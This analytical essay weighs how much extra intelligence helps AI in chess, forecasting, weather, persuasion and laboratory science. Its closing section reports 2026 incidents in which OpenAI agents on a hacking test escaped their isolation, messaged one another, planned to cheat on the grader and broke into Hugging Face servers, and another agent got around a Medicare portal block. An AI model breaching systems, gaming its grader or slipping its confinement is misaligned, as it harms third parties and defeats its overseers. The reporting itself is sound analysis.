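His argument depends on treating the Elo rating as the natural measure of skill. The last column of the table shows that the rating is logarithmic, because every 400 points multiply the ratio of points won to points lost by ten. Computer chess improved steadily when measured by rating and exponentially when measured by that ratio, but its expected score against a fixed human opponent has almost stopped rising. All three descriptions are correct, so whether returns diminish depends on how they are measured.

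Felten's evidence also does not fully support his conclusion. Good's argument is about what a more intelligent designer would do for the next design, whereas Felten's graph shows how more computing power affected chess programs, which did not design their successors in that period.

A top chess engine now nearly always beats a grandmaster, so we learn little from ordinary games between them. The developers of Leela Chess Zero, an open-source engine, therefore let it start without one of its pieces. Leela Chess Zero's *Fine tuning Lc0 network for odds games* (2024) reports an 18-game match in which the engine started without a knight against the grandmaster Aleksandr Lenderman, who had 15 minutes a game plus 10 seconds a move. Leela won 14 games, drew 2 and lost 2.

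Hikaru Nakamura, one of the world's best players at fast chess, did no better. The grandmaster Larry Kaufman reports in *Hikaru completes trilogy with Leela* that Nakamura lost 14–2 at blitz, where each player has a few minutes, when Leela started without a knight. He then lost 9.5–4.5 when it started without a rook, and was surprised that the bigger handicap hadn't helped him more. He drew a match at even faster speeds when it started without a queen.

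More thinking time helps people a great deal. Leela Chess Zero's *Leela Odds Tournament in Jerusalem* (2025) compares the engine's results without a rook at two speeds:

| | Blitz (3 minutes plus 2 seconds a move) | Classical (90 minutes plus 30 seconds a move) |
|---|---|---|
| Opponents' average rating | 2,714 | 2,166 |
| Leela's wins, draws and losses | 39, 11, 9 | 18, 8, 5 |
| Leela's share of the points | 75 percent | 71 percent |
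| Rating that such a result implies | 2,909 | 2,321 |

The last row comes from using the Elo formula to convert a score into a rating. Scoring 75 percent implies a lead of about 195 points, which gives the engine a blitz rating of 2,909. With the same missing rook, the engine was almost 600 points weaker at classical speed. If these ratings hold against other opponents, a grandmaster rated 2,800 would score about 35 percent against it in blitz and about 94 percent in classical chess.

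Games in which Leela starts without a knight show the same pattern. Leela Chess Zero's *Leela vs GM Joel Benjamin* (2025) describes a match in which the grandmaster Liang lost six of his ten three-minute games and drew the other four. In the match's four games at other time controls, he won one and drew three. Benjamin, another grandmaster, then played Leela at classical speed and led 4–3 with one game left, according to a message quoted in Blass's *GM Joel Benjamin vs Leela Knight Odds Classical match* (2025).

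So better play can be worth more than a rook, but how much more depends on how long the weaker side has to think. Outside chess, people may make up for much of what they lack in skill if they can slow a contest down, for example by freezing a bank account or cutting a network connection while they investigate. An AI that can force people to decide quickly gains more from its greater skill.

The handicap games also show that ability can keep growing after the usual score stops measuring it. Two engines that both score 99 percent against grandmasters look equally good until each has to play without a rook. Part of Leela's improvement came from specialised training. Its developers credit a tremendous improvement to switching to a network built for games with a missing piece. According to Leela Chess Zero's *Leela Odds Challenges on Lichess* (2026), by March 2026 they were offering $300 to the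 first strong titled player to come out ahead over 30 blitz games in which the engine gave up its queen for a knight at the start.

### Forecasting world events

Chance limits how accurately anyone can forecast world events. Narayanan and Kapoor predict that AI will not meaningfully outperform trained people at this. Their prediction depends on people already being close to the limit. Alexander usually disagrees with them, but in Astral Codex Ten's *The AI Superforecasters Are Here* he writes that he has thought about this prediction longer than any of their others and has no decisive answer to it.

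ForecastBench, a test run by the Forecasting Research Institute, compares AI systems with "superforecasters", people with exceptional records of prediction. Some of its questions come from prediction markets, where people bet on events. A program generates the rest from databases on subjects such as share prices and armed conflicts. The test uses the Brier score, which measures a forecast's squared error, so lower is better. In October 2025, the institute's *How well can large language models predict the future?* reported a score of 0.101 for the best model and 0.081 for the superforecasters. Models' scores were improving by about 0.016 a year.

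The Forecasting Research Institute's *AI models have likely reached parity with superforecasters on ForecastBench* reported in July 2026 that several AI systems were statistically indistinguishable from the superforecasters, and that one, from the company Cassi AI, ranked above the superforecasters' median on market questions. "Indistinguishable" means only that the data can't rule out equal skill. The superforecasters still led the overall table that month with 69.3 points, and Lightning Rod's own model came fourth with 67.7, according to the company's *AI reaches human superforecaster range*. An uninformed guess earns 50 on this scale and perfect foresight earns 100, according to Epoch AI.

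Good Judgment, which sells superforecasters' predictions and so has an interest in the result, raises serious objections to the comparison in *Not So Fast*. The superforecasters made their predictions once, in July 2024, working largely alone and rarely updating them. They usually discuss their forecasts, and controlled trials have found that teams beat individuals. Some AI systems also receive the market price before they answer. GPT-4.5's forecasts had a correlation of 0.994 with the prices it received, so it mostly reproduced the crowd's forecasts.

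The human scores also rest on few market questions. *The Copier Line* counts 57 resolved market questions for the superforecasters and 521 database questions, yet the two kinds carry equal weight in the overall score. This may help explain why the rankings move so quickly. In spring 2026 the superforecasters' Brier score on market questions was about 0.039 and the best AI's was 0.059, according to Good Judgment's *What ForecastBench Doesn't Measure (Yet)* (2026), but by July an AI was ahead.

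FutureEval, a series of tournaments on the forecasting site Metaculus, avoids several of these problems. Ten professional forecasters answer fresh questions each season. They have three days for each question and can discuss it, and they can't see the AIs' answers, nor the AIs theirs. Metaculus then combines the forecasts of the ten best AI systems and compares them with the professionals' combined forecasts. For a yes-or-no question that turns out yes, *FutureEval Spring Results* gives the score as:

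100 × ln(AI team's probability ÷ professionals' probability)

A score of zero means that the teams did equally well. Wilson (2026), in *FutureEval Summer 2026 Results*, lists the AI team's average for each season:

| Season | AI team's score against the professionals |
|---|---|
| Third quarter of 2024 | −11.3 |
| Fourth quarter of 2024 | −8.9 |
| First quarter of 2025 | −17.7 |
| Second quarter of 2025 | −20.0 |
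| Spring 2026 | −1.25 |
| Summer 2026 | −0.26 |

A score of −20 means the AI team typically gave the correct answer about 18 percent less probability than the professionals did, since e^(−0.2) ≈ 0.82. By summer 2026 the shortfall was about 0.3 percent, far too small to distinguish from luck. Individual professionals still took the top four places, and six of the top ten, in a combined ranking of people and AIs.

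AIs finished first, second and fifth in the Metaculus Cup, a forecasting tournament open to anyone, in September 2026. Hindustan Times' *Artificial intelligence now beats some of the best human forecasters* reports that the developer of the winning AI had spent under 150 hours and a couple of thousand dollars on it, and that the people who enter are not necessarily the world's best forecasters.

The fairest summary is that AI has drawn level with the best human forecasters on questions that resolve within a few months. That would look the same on the day of the test whether AI had hit a ceiling or was on its way past people. The rate of improvement gives a clue about the future, though not much of one. If Brier scores kept falling by 0.016 a year from the superforecasters' 0.081, they would reach zero in

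0.081 ÷ 0.016 ≈ 5 years

A score of zero would require certainty about everything, which is impossible if any of the events are matters of chance. Progress must therefore slow within a few years, and the score at which it slows will be the first good evidence of how much of the error is irreducible. Researchers would still have to check for copying, because an AI that learns to repeat human market prices will stop near the human level even if better forecasts are possible.

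It is even harder to predict what would happen if someone chose differently. For example, a government wants to know how a policy would change crime, not just what the crime rate will be. According to Astral Codex Ten's *The AI Forecasting Agenda*, a test around November 2025 found that AIs did significantly worse on these conditional questions. The experts Scott Alexander consulted thought AIs were still behind top superforecasters.

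Forecasts over many years have hardly been tested. Barak and Edelman argue in *AI will change the world, but won’t take it over* that ability matters less over long horizons, citing the army entrance scores of Swedish men. Doctors averaged 7.4, while chief executives of firms with at least 250 employees averaged 6.7 and earned three times as much. They suggest that long-term decisions reward something other than cognitive skill. But chief executives' scores in the same data rise with firm size, from 5.8 in the smallest group to 6.7 in the largest, so cognitive skill may matter among leaders too.

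Even a forecaster only slightly better than the market can gain a great deal by betting often. One developer at the company Preseen used an AI to turn $35 into $1.94 million in seven months on Kalshi, a prediction market. To see how small an edge this could take, suppose someone bets a tenth of her money each time at even odds and wins 55 percent of her bets. Her money typically grows per bet by a factor of:

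1.1^0.55 × 0.9^0.45 ≈ 1.005

After about 2,200 bets, or ten a day for seven months, $35 would become about $2 million. A person would struggle to research ten good bets a day, but an AI can examine hundreds of markets a week.

This was one of the best returns in Kalshi's history, so it isn't typical of what AI forecasters earn, and luck may have helped. The developer told Alexander that he could not repeat it, because his AI had already taken the easy money and similar AIs were now competing for the rest. The AI's edge was valuable, but its profits were also limited by how much money other people were willing to lose.

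AI forecasts are also cheap and fast. A prediction from human superforecasters can cost more than $10,000 and take a week, while the company FutureSearch charges a few dollars and takes ten minutes. Even if AI never became more accurate than the best people, it would still give almost anyone forecasts that only a few institutions can afford now.

### Weather

Weather forecasters have a firmer idea of how far ahead they could ever predict. The usual estimate is that chaos makes detailed forecasts useless after about two weeks, and AI has so far brought forecasters a little closer to that limit.

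The European Centre for Medium-Range Weather Forecasts (ECMWF) began issuing AI forecasts in 2025 alongside its physics-based ones. Haiden and Chevallier report in *Forecast performance 2025* that the AI's errors were typically 5 to 15 percent smaller than the physics-based model's in the medium range, which extends to about 15 days. For rain and snow, an improvement of about 10 percent was equivalent to between half a day and a day of extra warning. The AI was better at predicting the paths of tropical cyclones but tended to underestimate their strength.

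American results are similar. According to insideHPC's *NOAA Deploys AI-Driven Global Weather Models* (2025), an AI system at the US weather agency gave useful forecasts 18 to 24 hours further ahead than its physics-based counterpart. Combining the two worked better than using either alone, so the physics-based model was still useful.

A gain of about a day is roughly what one would expect from errors that grow exponentially. Suppose that errors double every five days, as an early computer model of the atmosphere suggested in 1966. The extra warning from a more accurate forecast is then:

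10 percent less error: 5 days × log₂(1 ÷ 0.9) ≈ 0.8 days

50 percent less error: 5 days × log₂(1 ÷ 0.5) = 5 days

To gain a whole week, a forecaster would have to remove about 62 percent of the error.

Vonich and Hakim (2025), in *Atmospheric Predictability Beyond 30 Days with Machine Learning*, argue that the limit on weather forecasting is longer than two weeks. They started with GraphCast, an AI weather model, and 732 forecasts from 2020. For each one, they adjusted the starting conditions until the forecast more closely matched the weather that followed. This reduced the error at ten days by an average of 86 percent. With a more precise version of the method, forecasts kept some skill for 33 days.

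Nobody could have made these forecasts at the time, because the method requires data on the weather being predicted. Vonich and Hakim present the result as proof that such starting conditions exist, and leave open whether anyone could find them in advance. They also fed the adjusted conditions into a different AI model, Pangu-Weather, and the improvement peaked at 21 percent after four days. Many of the adjustments must have compensated for GraphCast's own flaws, because adjustments that only corrected mistakes about the atmosphere should have helped Pangu-Weather nearly as much as GraphCast.

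*Missing the Butterfly and Predicting the Past* (Hassanzadeh, Li and colleagues, 2026) gives another reason to doubt that a month of skill in an AI model reveals a limit of the real atmosphere. It found that AI weather models lack the butterfly effect, in which the smallest errors grow fastest and soon spoil the forecast. The models learn from data that leave out the small, fast air movements where this growth begins. They can even "forecast" the past with some skill, which should be practically impossible because small errors grow extremely fast when the atmosphere is run backwards.

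The same flaw seems to make the models more accurate. The version of Pangu-Weather that advances the weather 24 hours at each step gave useful forecasts for 9.3 days. In the version with one-hour steps, errors grew much more realistically, but useful forecasts lasted only 2.0 days. Hassanzadeh and colleagues conclude that the best AI models learn how small movements affect large ones without inheriting the rapid errors of the small ones. Newer models that produce a range of possible forecasts have the same trouble with tiny errors, according to *Butterfly Effect and the Kinetic Energy Cascade* (2026).

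This makes it harder to use AI to measure the ceiling, but it also shows the risk of declaring a ceiling too soon. Researchers once estimated that forecasting the weather from past data alone would take about 10^30 years of records. Today's models use about 40 years. The old estimate did not apply to a method that could ignore most of the detail.

None of this has yet produced reliable forecasts for the third and fourth weeks. ECMWF's *2025 forecast evaluation met with positive feedback* still describes that range as very challenging. For now, better AI adds about a day of lead time, which is a small part of two weeks but valuable to a town that has to evacuate before a flood.

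### Persuasion

Nobody knows how persuasive an AI could become. Yudkowsky and others worry that a superintelligence could talk people into almost anything, while Barak and Edelman are sceptical. They point out that greater intelligence can be little help in talking a dog out of a bone or a child out of a toy. But adults understand language, which makes them easier to reason with than a dog and also easier to deceive, for example with a forged email.

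Kobi Hackenburg and colleagues have run the largest experiments on how persuasion changes with the size of an AI model. In *Scaling Language Model Size Yields Diminishing Returns for Single-Message Political Persuasion* (2025), they had 24 models of very different sizes write 720 messages on ten American political issues, then tested the messages on 25,982 people. The largest models were only slightly more persuasive than models less than a tenth of their size. That difference largely disappeared once the researchers accounted for whether a message was coherent and on topic. Small models sometimes failed at this, while the larger ones nearly always succeeded and so had little room to improve on it.

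An AI can't respond to a reader's objections in a single message. In *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI* (2025), Hackenburg and colleagues had 76,977 people in Britain talk with 19 models about 707 political issues, and measured how far their opinions moved. Conversations with two leading models were 41 and 52 percent more persuasive than single written messages from the same models.

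The second study also separated the effects of scale, training and tailoring. A model trained with ten times as much computing moved opinions about 1.6 points further on a 100-point scale. At that rate, a developer would need a thousand times the computing to gain about 5 points. Extra training aimed at persuasion made models up to 51 percent more persuasive, and better instructions made them up to 27 percent more persuasive. Tailoring the argument to the individual added less than a point.

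The most effective instruction was to fill the conversation with facts and evidence, but the changes that made models more persuasive also tended to make their claims less accurate. An AI can produce relevant-sounding claims faster than a person can check them, which may be a bigger advantage than any understanding of the listener.

These results count against the idea that making a model larger automatically makes it highly skilled at manipulation. They are less reassuring about misuse, because specialised training is much cheaper than building a giant model. A small open model with such training became about as persuasive as GPT-4o, a leading model at the time, and a government that monitored only the largest models would miss it.

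The experiments also measured opinions about politics, which people can change without giving anything up. Persuading someone to reveal a password or disable an alarm is a different task, and a single success may be enough. In an election, a shift of a few points may matter only if the race is close and the effect lasts until people vote, but an AI can hold far more conversations than any team of canvassers.

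### What the four cases say about extra ability

In all four, a fixed improvement in the result takes a multiplied effort, but the value of that improvement varies a great deal.

| | What limits the result | What AI has achieved | Where further gains could come from |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chess | No score can exceed 100 percent | Beats top grandmasters at blitz without a rook | Larger handicaps, longer games and stronger rivals |
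| World events | Chance and missing information, by an unknown amount | Level with teams of professionals over a few months | Longer horizons, conditional questions and many small bets |
| Weather | Chaos, at around two weeks | Up to about a day of extra warning | Better starting measurements and hybrid models |
| Persuasion | Unknown | Moves political opinions, with small gains from scale | Specialised training and more conversations |

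The difference between a contest and a task explains much of this. A weather forecaster has no opponent, so a forecast that is one percent better is worth about one percent more. A trader or a chess player competes with somebody else, and a small advantage can decide who gets everything at stake. AI could therefore be near the ceiling on a task and still have an advantage in a contest over the same task. If two traders both make nearly the best possible forecasts, the slightly better one can still take the other's money, as long as they bet often enough and trading costs are low.

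For the same reason, a large advantage in one contest is weak evidence about another. Leela's skill at chess is worth a rook at blitz, but nobody has found a comparable measure of how much skill at persuasion helps someone take over a company, for example. Chess has fixed rules and quick results, and Leela's developers could train it on as many games as they liked. Someone trying to take over a company usually gets few attempts, and the shareholders may change the rules after the first.

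Narayanan and Kapoor's prediction about forecasting still held in December 2026, but the team of professionals was only a fraction of a point ahead of AI. The prediction had looked safe a year earlier, but AI has since closed nearly the whole gap. A near tie would be expected whether they are right about the ceiling or AI is about to pass it.

No one has yet properly tested their prediction about persuasion, because the large experiments measured only opinions. Hackenburg and colleagues found that scale adds little, which fits the prediction, but the gains from specialised training fit it less well. The answer for forecasting should come sooner. Alexander wrote in July 2026 that we would have a good idea within a year of whether AI levels off near the best human forecasters, and that two years should be enough to settle it.

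## Whether experiments and access set the pace

Ball and Mukunda argue that even a very intelligent AI would have to wait for experiments. Luuk (2026), in *AI Governance Should Prioritize Control and Knowledge Boundaries Over Limiting Intelligence*, expresses a similar claim in equations and a simulation.

### Intelligence, knowledge and control

Luuk, a researcher at the drug company Pfizer, writes an agent's competence, its ability to bring about large effects in the world, as a sum of three terms:

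competence = IKC + KC + C

I is intelligence, K is knowledge and C is control, each on a scale from 0 to 1. Luuk uses "intelligence" narrowly to mean skill at choosing hypotheses that an experiment will confirm, given fixed knowledge and computing power. Knowledge covers the relevant facts an agent can reach without running experiments or breaking in anywhere. Control is the set of actions the agent can take with its current permissions and tools, which is close to what others call access.

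The first term stands for discovering something new and acting on it, and the second for following a known procedure. The third covers what someone with enough authority can do without understanding much, as when a dictator of ordinary ability ruins a country. If control is zero, all three terms are zero.

The formula can also be written as C × (1 + K + IK). Doubling control therefore always doubles competence, while raising intelligence from zero to its maximum adds at most half (from 2C to 3C, when K is 1). So the formula makes control more important than intelligence by assumption, not because of evidence. Luuk chose it as the simplest expression that fits a few plausible conditions, and calls it an accounting device, not a calibrated law. It separates the three ingredients well, but it can't justify Luuk's advice that governments should restrict control and knowledge before intelligence.

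### The odds of a productive test

Luuk's second formula does more work. An agent has a list of hypotheses to test, and a share r of them are productive, meaning that testing them leads to progress. With probability β, the agent's intelligence, it picks the best hypothesis on the list. Otherwise it picks one at random:

chance of a productive test = β + (1 − β)r

Suppose one hypothesis in ten is productive, so r = 0.1:

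β = 0.9: 0.9 + 0.1 × 0.1 = 0.91

β = 0.1: 0.1 + 0.9 × 0.1 = 0.19

The more intelligent agent succeeds about 4.8 times as often. If each test takes 100 days, it needs about 110 days per success, while the less intelligent agent needs about 526. Greater intelligence could save at most another ten days per success, because even an agent that always chose correctly would need 100.

When productive hypotheses are rarer, lucky guesses help the weaker agent less, and the ratio rises towards 0.9 ÷ 0.1 = 9, which it can't exceed however hard the problem is.

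That ceiling of nine depends on the β Luuk gives the weaker agent. A β of 0.1 means that people pick the best available hypothesis one time in ten by skill rather than luck. Luuk cites an estimate of about 10^33 potentially interesting drug-like molecules, and nobody has measured how often chemists pick the best one to test. If β were 0.001 for people and only one hypothesis in a thousand were productive, each success would take people about 137 years of 100-day tests. An AI with a β of 0.9 would take 111 days, which is about 450 times faster.

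The formula does give a minimum time, because no agent can succeed in less time than one test takes. People probably exceed that minimum by very different amounts in different fields.

### Six simulated scenarios

In Luuk's simulation, an agent works through 100 real hypotheses, some of which it can test only after confirming others. Most scenarios add duds, hypotheses that can never lead anywhere. Luuk ran each scenario 100 times at five levels of intelligence and measured how long the agent took to make all the progress it could. The table compares an ordinary agent (β = 0.1) with a superintelligent one (β = 0.9). A digital test takes one unit of time, and a physical test takes 100.

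| Scenario | Knowledge at the start | Duds per real hypothesis | Ordinary agent's time | Superintelligent agent's time | Speed-up |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Connecting the dots | 70% | 0 | 22.0 | 12.2 | 1.8 |
| Disaster waiting to happen | 70% | 3 | 97.8 | 13.1 | 7.5 |
| Digital | 10% | 9 | 90.3 | 10.5 | 8.6 |
| Digital, with authorisation delays | 10% | 9 | 146 | 51.5 | 2.8 |
| Physical | 10% | 9 | 8,753 | 979 | 8.9 |
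| Physical, with authorisation delays | 10% | 9 | 10,093 | 1,846 | 5.5 |

Luuk uses the first two rows to argue that stories of a sudden AI takeover face a dilemma. When most hypotheses are worth testing, intelligence gives only a small advantage. Adding duds makes the advantage much larger, but mainly because the ordinary agent wastes time testing them. The superintelligent agent takes about as long as before. In the physical world, where most of these stories take place, each test is slow for everyone.

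This is a good argument that a takeover requiring new physical inventions would not happen within days. It is less reassuring over a few years. If one unit is a day, the superintelligent agent in the physical scenario finishes in 2.7 years and the ordinary one in 24. A government that could develop a new weapon in under three years while its rivals needed 24 would have an enormous advantage.

In the scenarios with delays, ten key hypotheses need authorisation, so testing them takes 20 times as long in the digital case and five times as long in the physical one. Luuk stresses that the delays affect the superintelligent agent most. This is true in proportion, since in the digital case its time grows almost fivefold while the ordinary agent's grows by about 60 percent. But the ordinary agent loses more time in total, 56 units against 41. Even with the delays, the superintelligent agent finishes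 well before an ordinary agent without them.

The simulation probably understates how much the need for permission can limit an agent, because its safety board is slow but always approves, while a real board can refuse. But the simulated agent never tries to get around the board, which may make the simulation overstate this effect.

### What a smarter agent could change

Luuk admits that the fixed length of a test is the model's strongest assumption. A smarter agent might design a test that answers several questions at once or find a quicker substitute. Luuk replies that somebody would have to check the new method first, which also takes time, but accepts that later tests could then be much faster. Suppose an agent needs nine results in a row and each test takes 100 days. If it first spends 200 days developing a method that takes ten days per test, it finishes in 290 days instead of 900.

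Running tests in parallel can help as much as intelligence. Give the ordinary agent from the first example ten laboratories, and let it test ten independent hypotheses at once:

1 − 0.81^10 ≈ 0.88

It now has an 88 percent chance of at least one success in each 100-day round, or one successful round about every 114 days on average. That almost matches the superintelligent agent with one laboratory. Luuk points out that parallel tests don't help when each experiment depends on the result of the last, and that somebody has to provide the laboratories. The need for laboratories makes money and permission more important.

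The model caps intelligence at 1, the level at which an agent always makes the best choice from the list it has. This also leaves out a better scientist, who might notice that the list is a bad one or find a theory that answers a hundred of its questions together. Luuk answers that even good theories need confirmation, and gives the example of the Higgs boson, a particle that physicists predicted in 1964 and detected only in 2012. But people can act on a theory before they have fully confirmed it. The United States dropped a uranium bomb on Hiroshima without first testing the design in a full explosion, although scientists had tested many of its parts.

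Purely digital work avoids most of the delay, as Luuk accepts. It also benefits from raw speed, which the formula for β leaves out. Anthropic reported in January 2026 that Biomni, a biology research agent that uses Claude, had finished a data analysis in 35 minutes. The estimate for a human expert was three weeks, which is roughly 200 times as long in working hours.

*Limits to Learning*, an essay on an online forum, points out that the real world does not offer the almost unlimited practice that AlphaGo Zero had at Go. It predicts that an AI trying to take over the world, with nobody to imitate, would have to fail conspicuously before it succeeded. That seems right for building an unfamiliar weapon, but it is much less convincing for hacking, because an attacker can often install a copy of the target's software and fail in private as many times as necessary.

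### Novices with a chatbot

*Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong, Kleinman and colleagues, 2026) reports the best experiment on whether AI advice can replace laboratory skill. For eight weeks in the summer of 2025, 153 people with little experience worked in a real laboratory on tasks that together resemble making a virus from a known genetic sequence. About half could use the internet and the leading chatbots of the time, without the usual safety filters, while the others could use only the internet. Nobody taught either group the techniques, but participants could try each task as often as they liked.

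Four of the 77 people with chatbots completed the three core tasks (5.2 percent), as did five of the 76 without (6.6 percent), a difference too small to be meaningful. The chatbots seemed to help most with growing cells, where 69 percent of the people with chatbots succeeded, compared with 55 percent of those without, and did so about six days sooner. When Hong and colleagues pooled all the tasks, they estimated that a chatbot made success on a typical task about 1.4 times as likely, with a 95 percent range from 0.74 to 2.62. The chatbots could therefore have done anything from moderately hindering people to helping them a lot.

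This supports Luuk's view that a lack of knowledge and practice can hold people back even when they have a laboratory and an intelligent adviser. Both groups rated YouTube as the most helpful resource, presumably because copying a hand movement is easier than following a description of one.

But the chatbots caused some of the failures. In the DNA assembly task, they often suggested the wrong sequences or materials, and a more capable model could get those right. By December 2026 the models in the trial were more than a year old. The trial also tested only beginners. A trained biologist already has the manual skills and might get more from good advice.

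### An enzyme nobody understands yet

In September 2026 Anthropic announced that its agents had found an unusual enzyme system in viruses that infect bacteria. According to Scripps News' *Anthropic’s ‘Claude-led’ CRISPR-like discovery is sparking controversy*, 950 agents spent 21 hours searching for interesting examples of reverse transcriptase, an enzyme that copies RNA into DNA. They picked out 3,500 and narrowed these to 20. One agent noticed repeating DNA beside the gene for one of the enzymes, somewhat like the repeats in CRISPR, the bacterial defence system that scientists turned into a gene-editing tool.

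*Autonomous AI agents discover reverse transcriptases with tandem repeat arrays*, by Yoon, Athukoralage and colleagues, reports that the search covered 1.9 billion clusters of related proteins. Hindustan Times' *Anthropic unveils discovery of new enzyme system spotted by Claude model* reports that the same work would take an expert weeks or months, and that people carried out all the laboratory experiments. Those experiments showed that the repeats are active during infection, but not what they do. Anthropic's *Claude discovers a novel enzyme system* (2026), which the company updated five weeks after the announcement, still describes the function as unknown.

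How much of the search the AI did alone is also in dispute. Mario Rodríguez Mestre, a recent doctoral graduate of the University of Copenhagen, told CNN that his unpublished work, which he had shared with Claude, described essentially the same finding. He did not accuse Anthropic of taking his work, and thought it more likely that people had guided the search more than the company suggested.

Bonnie Berger, who leads a computational biology group at MIT, says that scientists find interesting patterns in DNA fairly often and that the bottleneck is working out what they do. TecnoAndroid's *Claude scopre un enzima simile a CRISPR* reports her comments and compares the enzyme Claude found with CRISPR itself. Researchers discovered the CRISPR repeats in 1987, took about twenty years to understand them, and needed almost twenty more to get a drug approved. If Claude saved two months on a 36-year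 path, it shortened that path by about half a percent.

That comparison is a little unfair to AI, because scientists did not spend all those years waiting for experiments. In 2005 several groups compared sequences on a computer and found that pieces of DNA between the repeats matched viruses, which was an important part of the answer. The databases had to contain enough viral DNA for the matches to be found, but somebody also had to look for them. An AI that searched all the sequences might have found the matches soon after the data arrived, though people would still have had to test the idea on living bacteria.

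### Drugs and clinical trials

AI has sped up drug design more than drug testing. The Next Web's *Anthropic says Claude designed working protein binders* reports that protein engineers have usually needed months to design a binder, a small protein that attaches to a chosen target in the body. Anthropic gave its models a 48-hour session with up to 12,500 hours of chip time, equivalent to about 260 chips running continuously. Anthropic's *Claude accelerates protein design* describes the results as equal to or better than those of leading human experts.

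A protein that sticks to its target in a dish still has to pass safety tests, animal studies and clinical trials. No drug discovered by AI had full approval from the US Food and Drug Administration by August 2026, according to Enterprise DNA (2026). Luuk estimates that making a molecule takes days to weeks, toxicity tests take weeks to months, clinical trials take years, and observing long-term effects sometimes takes decades. If design takes a year and testing takes ten, cutting design to two days brings the drug to patients only about 9 percent sooner.

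Better choices about what to test could still produce more drugs without shortening any trial. If a company starts ten trials a year and gets one approved medicine, an AI that tripled its success rate would give it three. Each medicine would take as long to reach patients as before. Whether intelligence speeds up medicine therefore depends on whether we measure the wait for a particular cure or the number of cures per decade.

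The length of testing doesn't depend only on biology, either. In January 2020 scientists at Moderna and the US government settled on the design of a Covid vaccine within days of seeing the virus's genetic sequence. American regulators authorised it for emergency use that December. Almost all of the delay was testing and manufacture, as Luuk would expect. But the process took eleven months instead of ten years because governments paid in advance, regulators reviewed the data quickly and the virus was common enough for trials to produce results fast. Trials for a slow-growing cancer could not have produced results that fast, however much money or permission the researchers had.

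### Laboratories that run themselves

Automated laboratories can shorten the delay. Asharq Al-Awsat's *حين يختار المختبر تجربته التالية… الذكاء الاصطناعي يدخل صميم الاكتشاف* describes PoLARIS, an American system that ran 120 experiments in 12 hours to make a lead-free nanomaterial glow more brightly. It mixed the ingredients in tiny droplets, measured the light and used each result to choose the next recipe. In this kind of chemistry, engineers have already reduced the time each test takes, which Luuk treats as fixed.

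AutoDNA, at Shanghai Jiao Tong University, may be the most independent laboratory so far. Freedom Bunker's *China's New 'AutoDNA' AI Lab Needs Humans For Just Two Chores* (2026) reports that its AI agents design and run DNA experiments from one typed request, using robotic arms and more than 20 types of equipment. People only restock the chemicals and service the machines. AutoDNA matched experts' yields in making DNA and ran several procedures at once 3.2 times faster. This gain is useful but much smaller than the gap between 21 hours and several months in the enzyme search.

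The benefit of adding a clever agent to the robots varies. In *A Physical Testbed for Self-Driving Laboratories* (2026), a language model matched a target colour of dye in fewer rounds than a standard optimisation program did. In *La Agente Óptima* (2026), an agent raised the yield of a chemical process from 30 to 59 percent in five days and 23 experiments. In another task, it noticed partway through that a measurement had gone wrong and corrected it, but finished just short of its target. Luuk's β does not capture the time saved by noticing a bad measurement, because the agent had already chosen what to test.

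Google's engineers found that an AI agent also needs experiments to catch its own mistakes. Science and Technology Daily's *AI智能体自主完成湿实验室闭环测试* (2026) describes a test in which their system wrongly identified a molecule as better for detecting the protein myoglobin. A control experiment showed that the molecule did not really recognise myoglobin. The system changed its design rules and did better in the next round. Google calls the system a research prototype, and scientists still check its plans and supervise the robot.

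These successes come from narrow set-ups. *From Language Models to World-Acting Systems* (2026), a review of AI agents, concludes that agents can use test results to improve their next design within a limited apparatus, but that nobody has demonstrated one that can do general scientific work unattended. It cites a 2025 study in which models that answered scientific questions well were not reliably good at laboratory work. Yuval Elani, a biochemical engineer at Imperial College London, told CNN that robots are not close to doing the fiddly one-off tasks that a good student does almost by instinct.

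Even a good automated laboratory can test hypotheses more slowly than an AI produces them. At Chalmers University of Technology in Sweden, a system produced 1,933 hypotheses about yeast involving 16 amino acids, and its robots tested five of the 16, according to The Brighter Side's *Scientists build an AI that can propose experiments*. People still did some of the physical work. Milad Abolhasani, a chemical engineer at North Carolina State University, wants to connect laboratories so that each can learn from the others' results and repeat fewer experiments. This would help most where an experiment takes minutes, as with glowing droplets. It would help less with yeast, because a robot can prepare a thousand cultures overnight but can't make them grow in six minutes.

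Automation also lets an AI do more without help. In the trial with novices, the chatbots relied on beginners to do the physical work, and almost all of those beginners failed. An agent running a laboratory like AutoDNA would need people mainly to refill the bottles and repair the machines, and they could do both without knowing the experiment's purpose.

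## Whether danger comes from capability or access, and what rules should target

An AI can run an automated laboratory only if somebody connects it to one. But in the summer of 2026, OpenAI's agents got into computer systems that nobody had meant them to enter. People who fear rising capability and people who blame careless control of access both cite these incidents, but they want different rules because they explain the incidents differently.

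### What the agents did

In July, OpenAI ran tens of thousands of agents on a test of hacking skill. It intended each to work alone, without internet access. Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt (2026), in *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration*, found that about 1,200 of them discovered a way to contact one another and exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files in under a week. About 700 went on to attack Hugging Face. Wijk and Cotra work at METR and Greenblatt at Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation. They spent six days at OpenAI and took no payment.

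Most of these agents had a task that they could not do. OpenAI reports that no model has ever solved 198 of the test's 898 tasks, and that these 198 supplied 93 percent of the tasks the agents discussed on their message board. An unsolved task was therefore far more likely to come up there than one of the other 700:

(0.93 ÷ 198) ÷ (0.07 ÷ 700) ≈ 47 times as likely

The agents soon worked out how to get the right answers by cheating, but they wrongly believed that an automated grader would read the record of their work and fail them for it. They attacked Hugging Face mainly to learn how the grader worked.

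The agents ran their own commands on 41 of Hugging Face's servers, copied four private collections of code and read some internal data. Less than 13 hours after first getting in, they had administrator-level control of several groups of machines. Hugging Face's *Security incident disclosure* (2026) reports no sign of tampering with the company's public models and datasets. Hugging Face noticed the intrusion first, and OpenAI did not connect it with its own agents until 20 July, a week after the attack.

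Another OpenAI agent had broken into an Australian government website on 18 June. It was researching public spending on medicine when a statistics portal run by Medicare, the national health insurer, blocked its access to some information. According to Information Age's *OpenAI agent hacks Medicare web portal*, the agent got around the block and reached aggregate health statistics and the names of internal files. OpenAI found no evidence that the agent had seen patient records, and the deputy prime minister called the impact "relatively minor".

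The delay annoyed the government more. OpenAI first notified it on 10 September, 84 days after the breach, by emailing a public mailbox. The news took another five days to reach the national cyber security centre. The government's own systems had not detected the breach either, and Cyprus Mail's *OpenAI agent hacks Australian government health portal* (2026) reports that investigators will look into why.

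### Better agents or poor supervision

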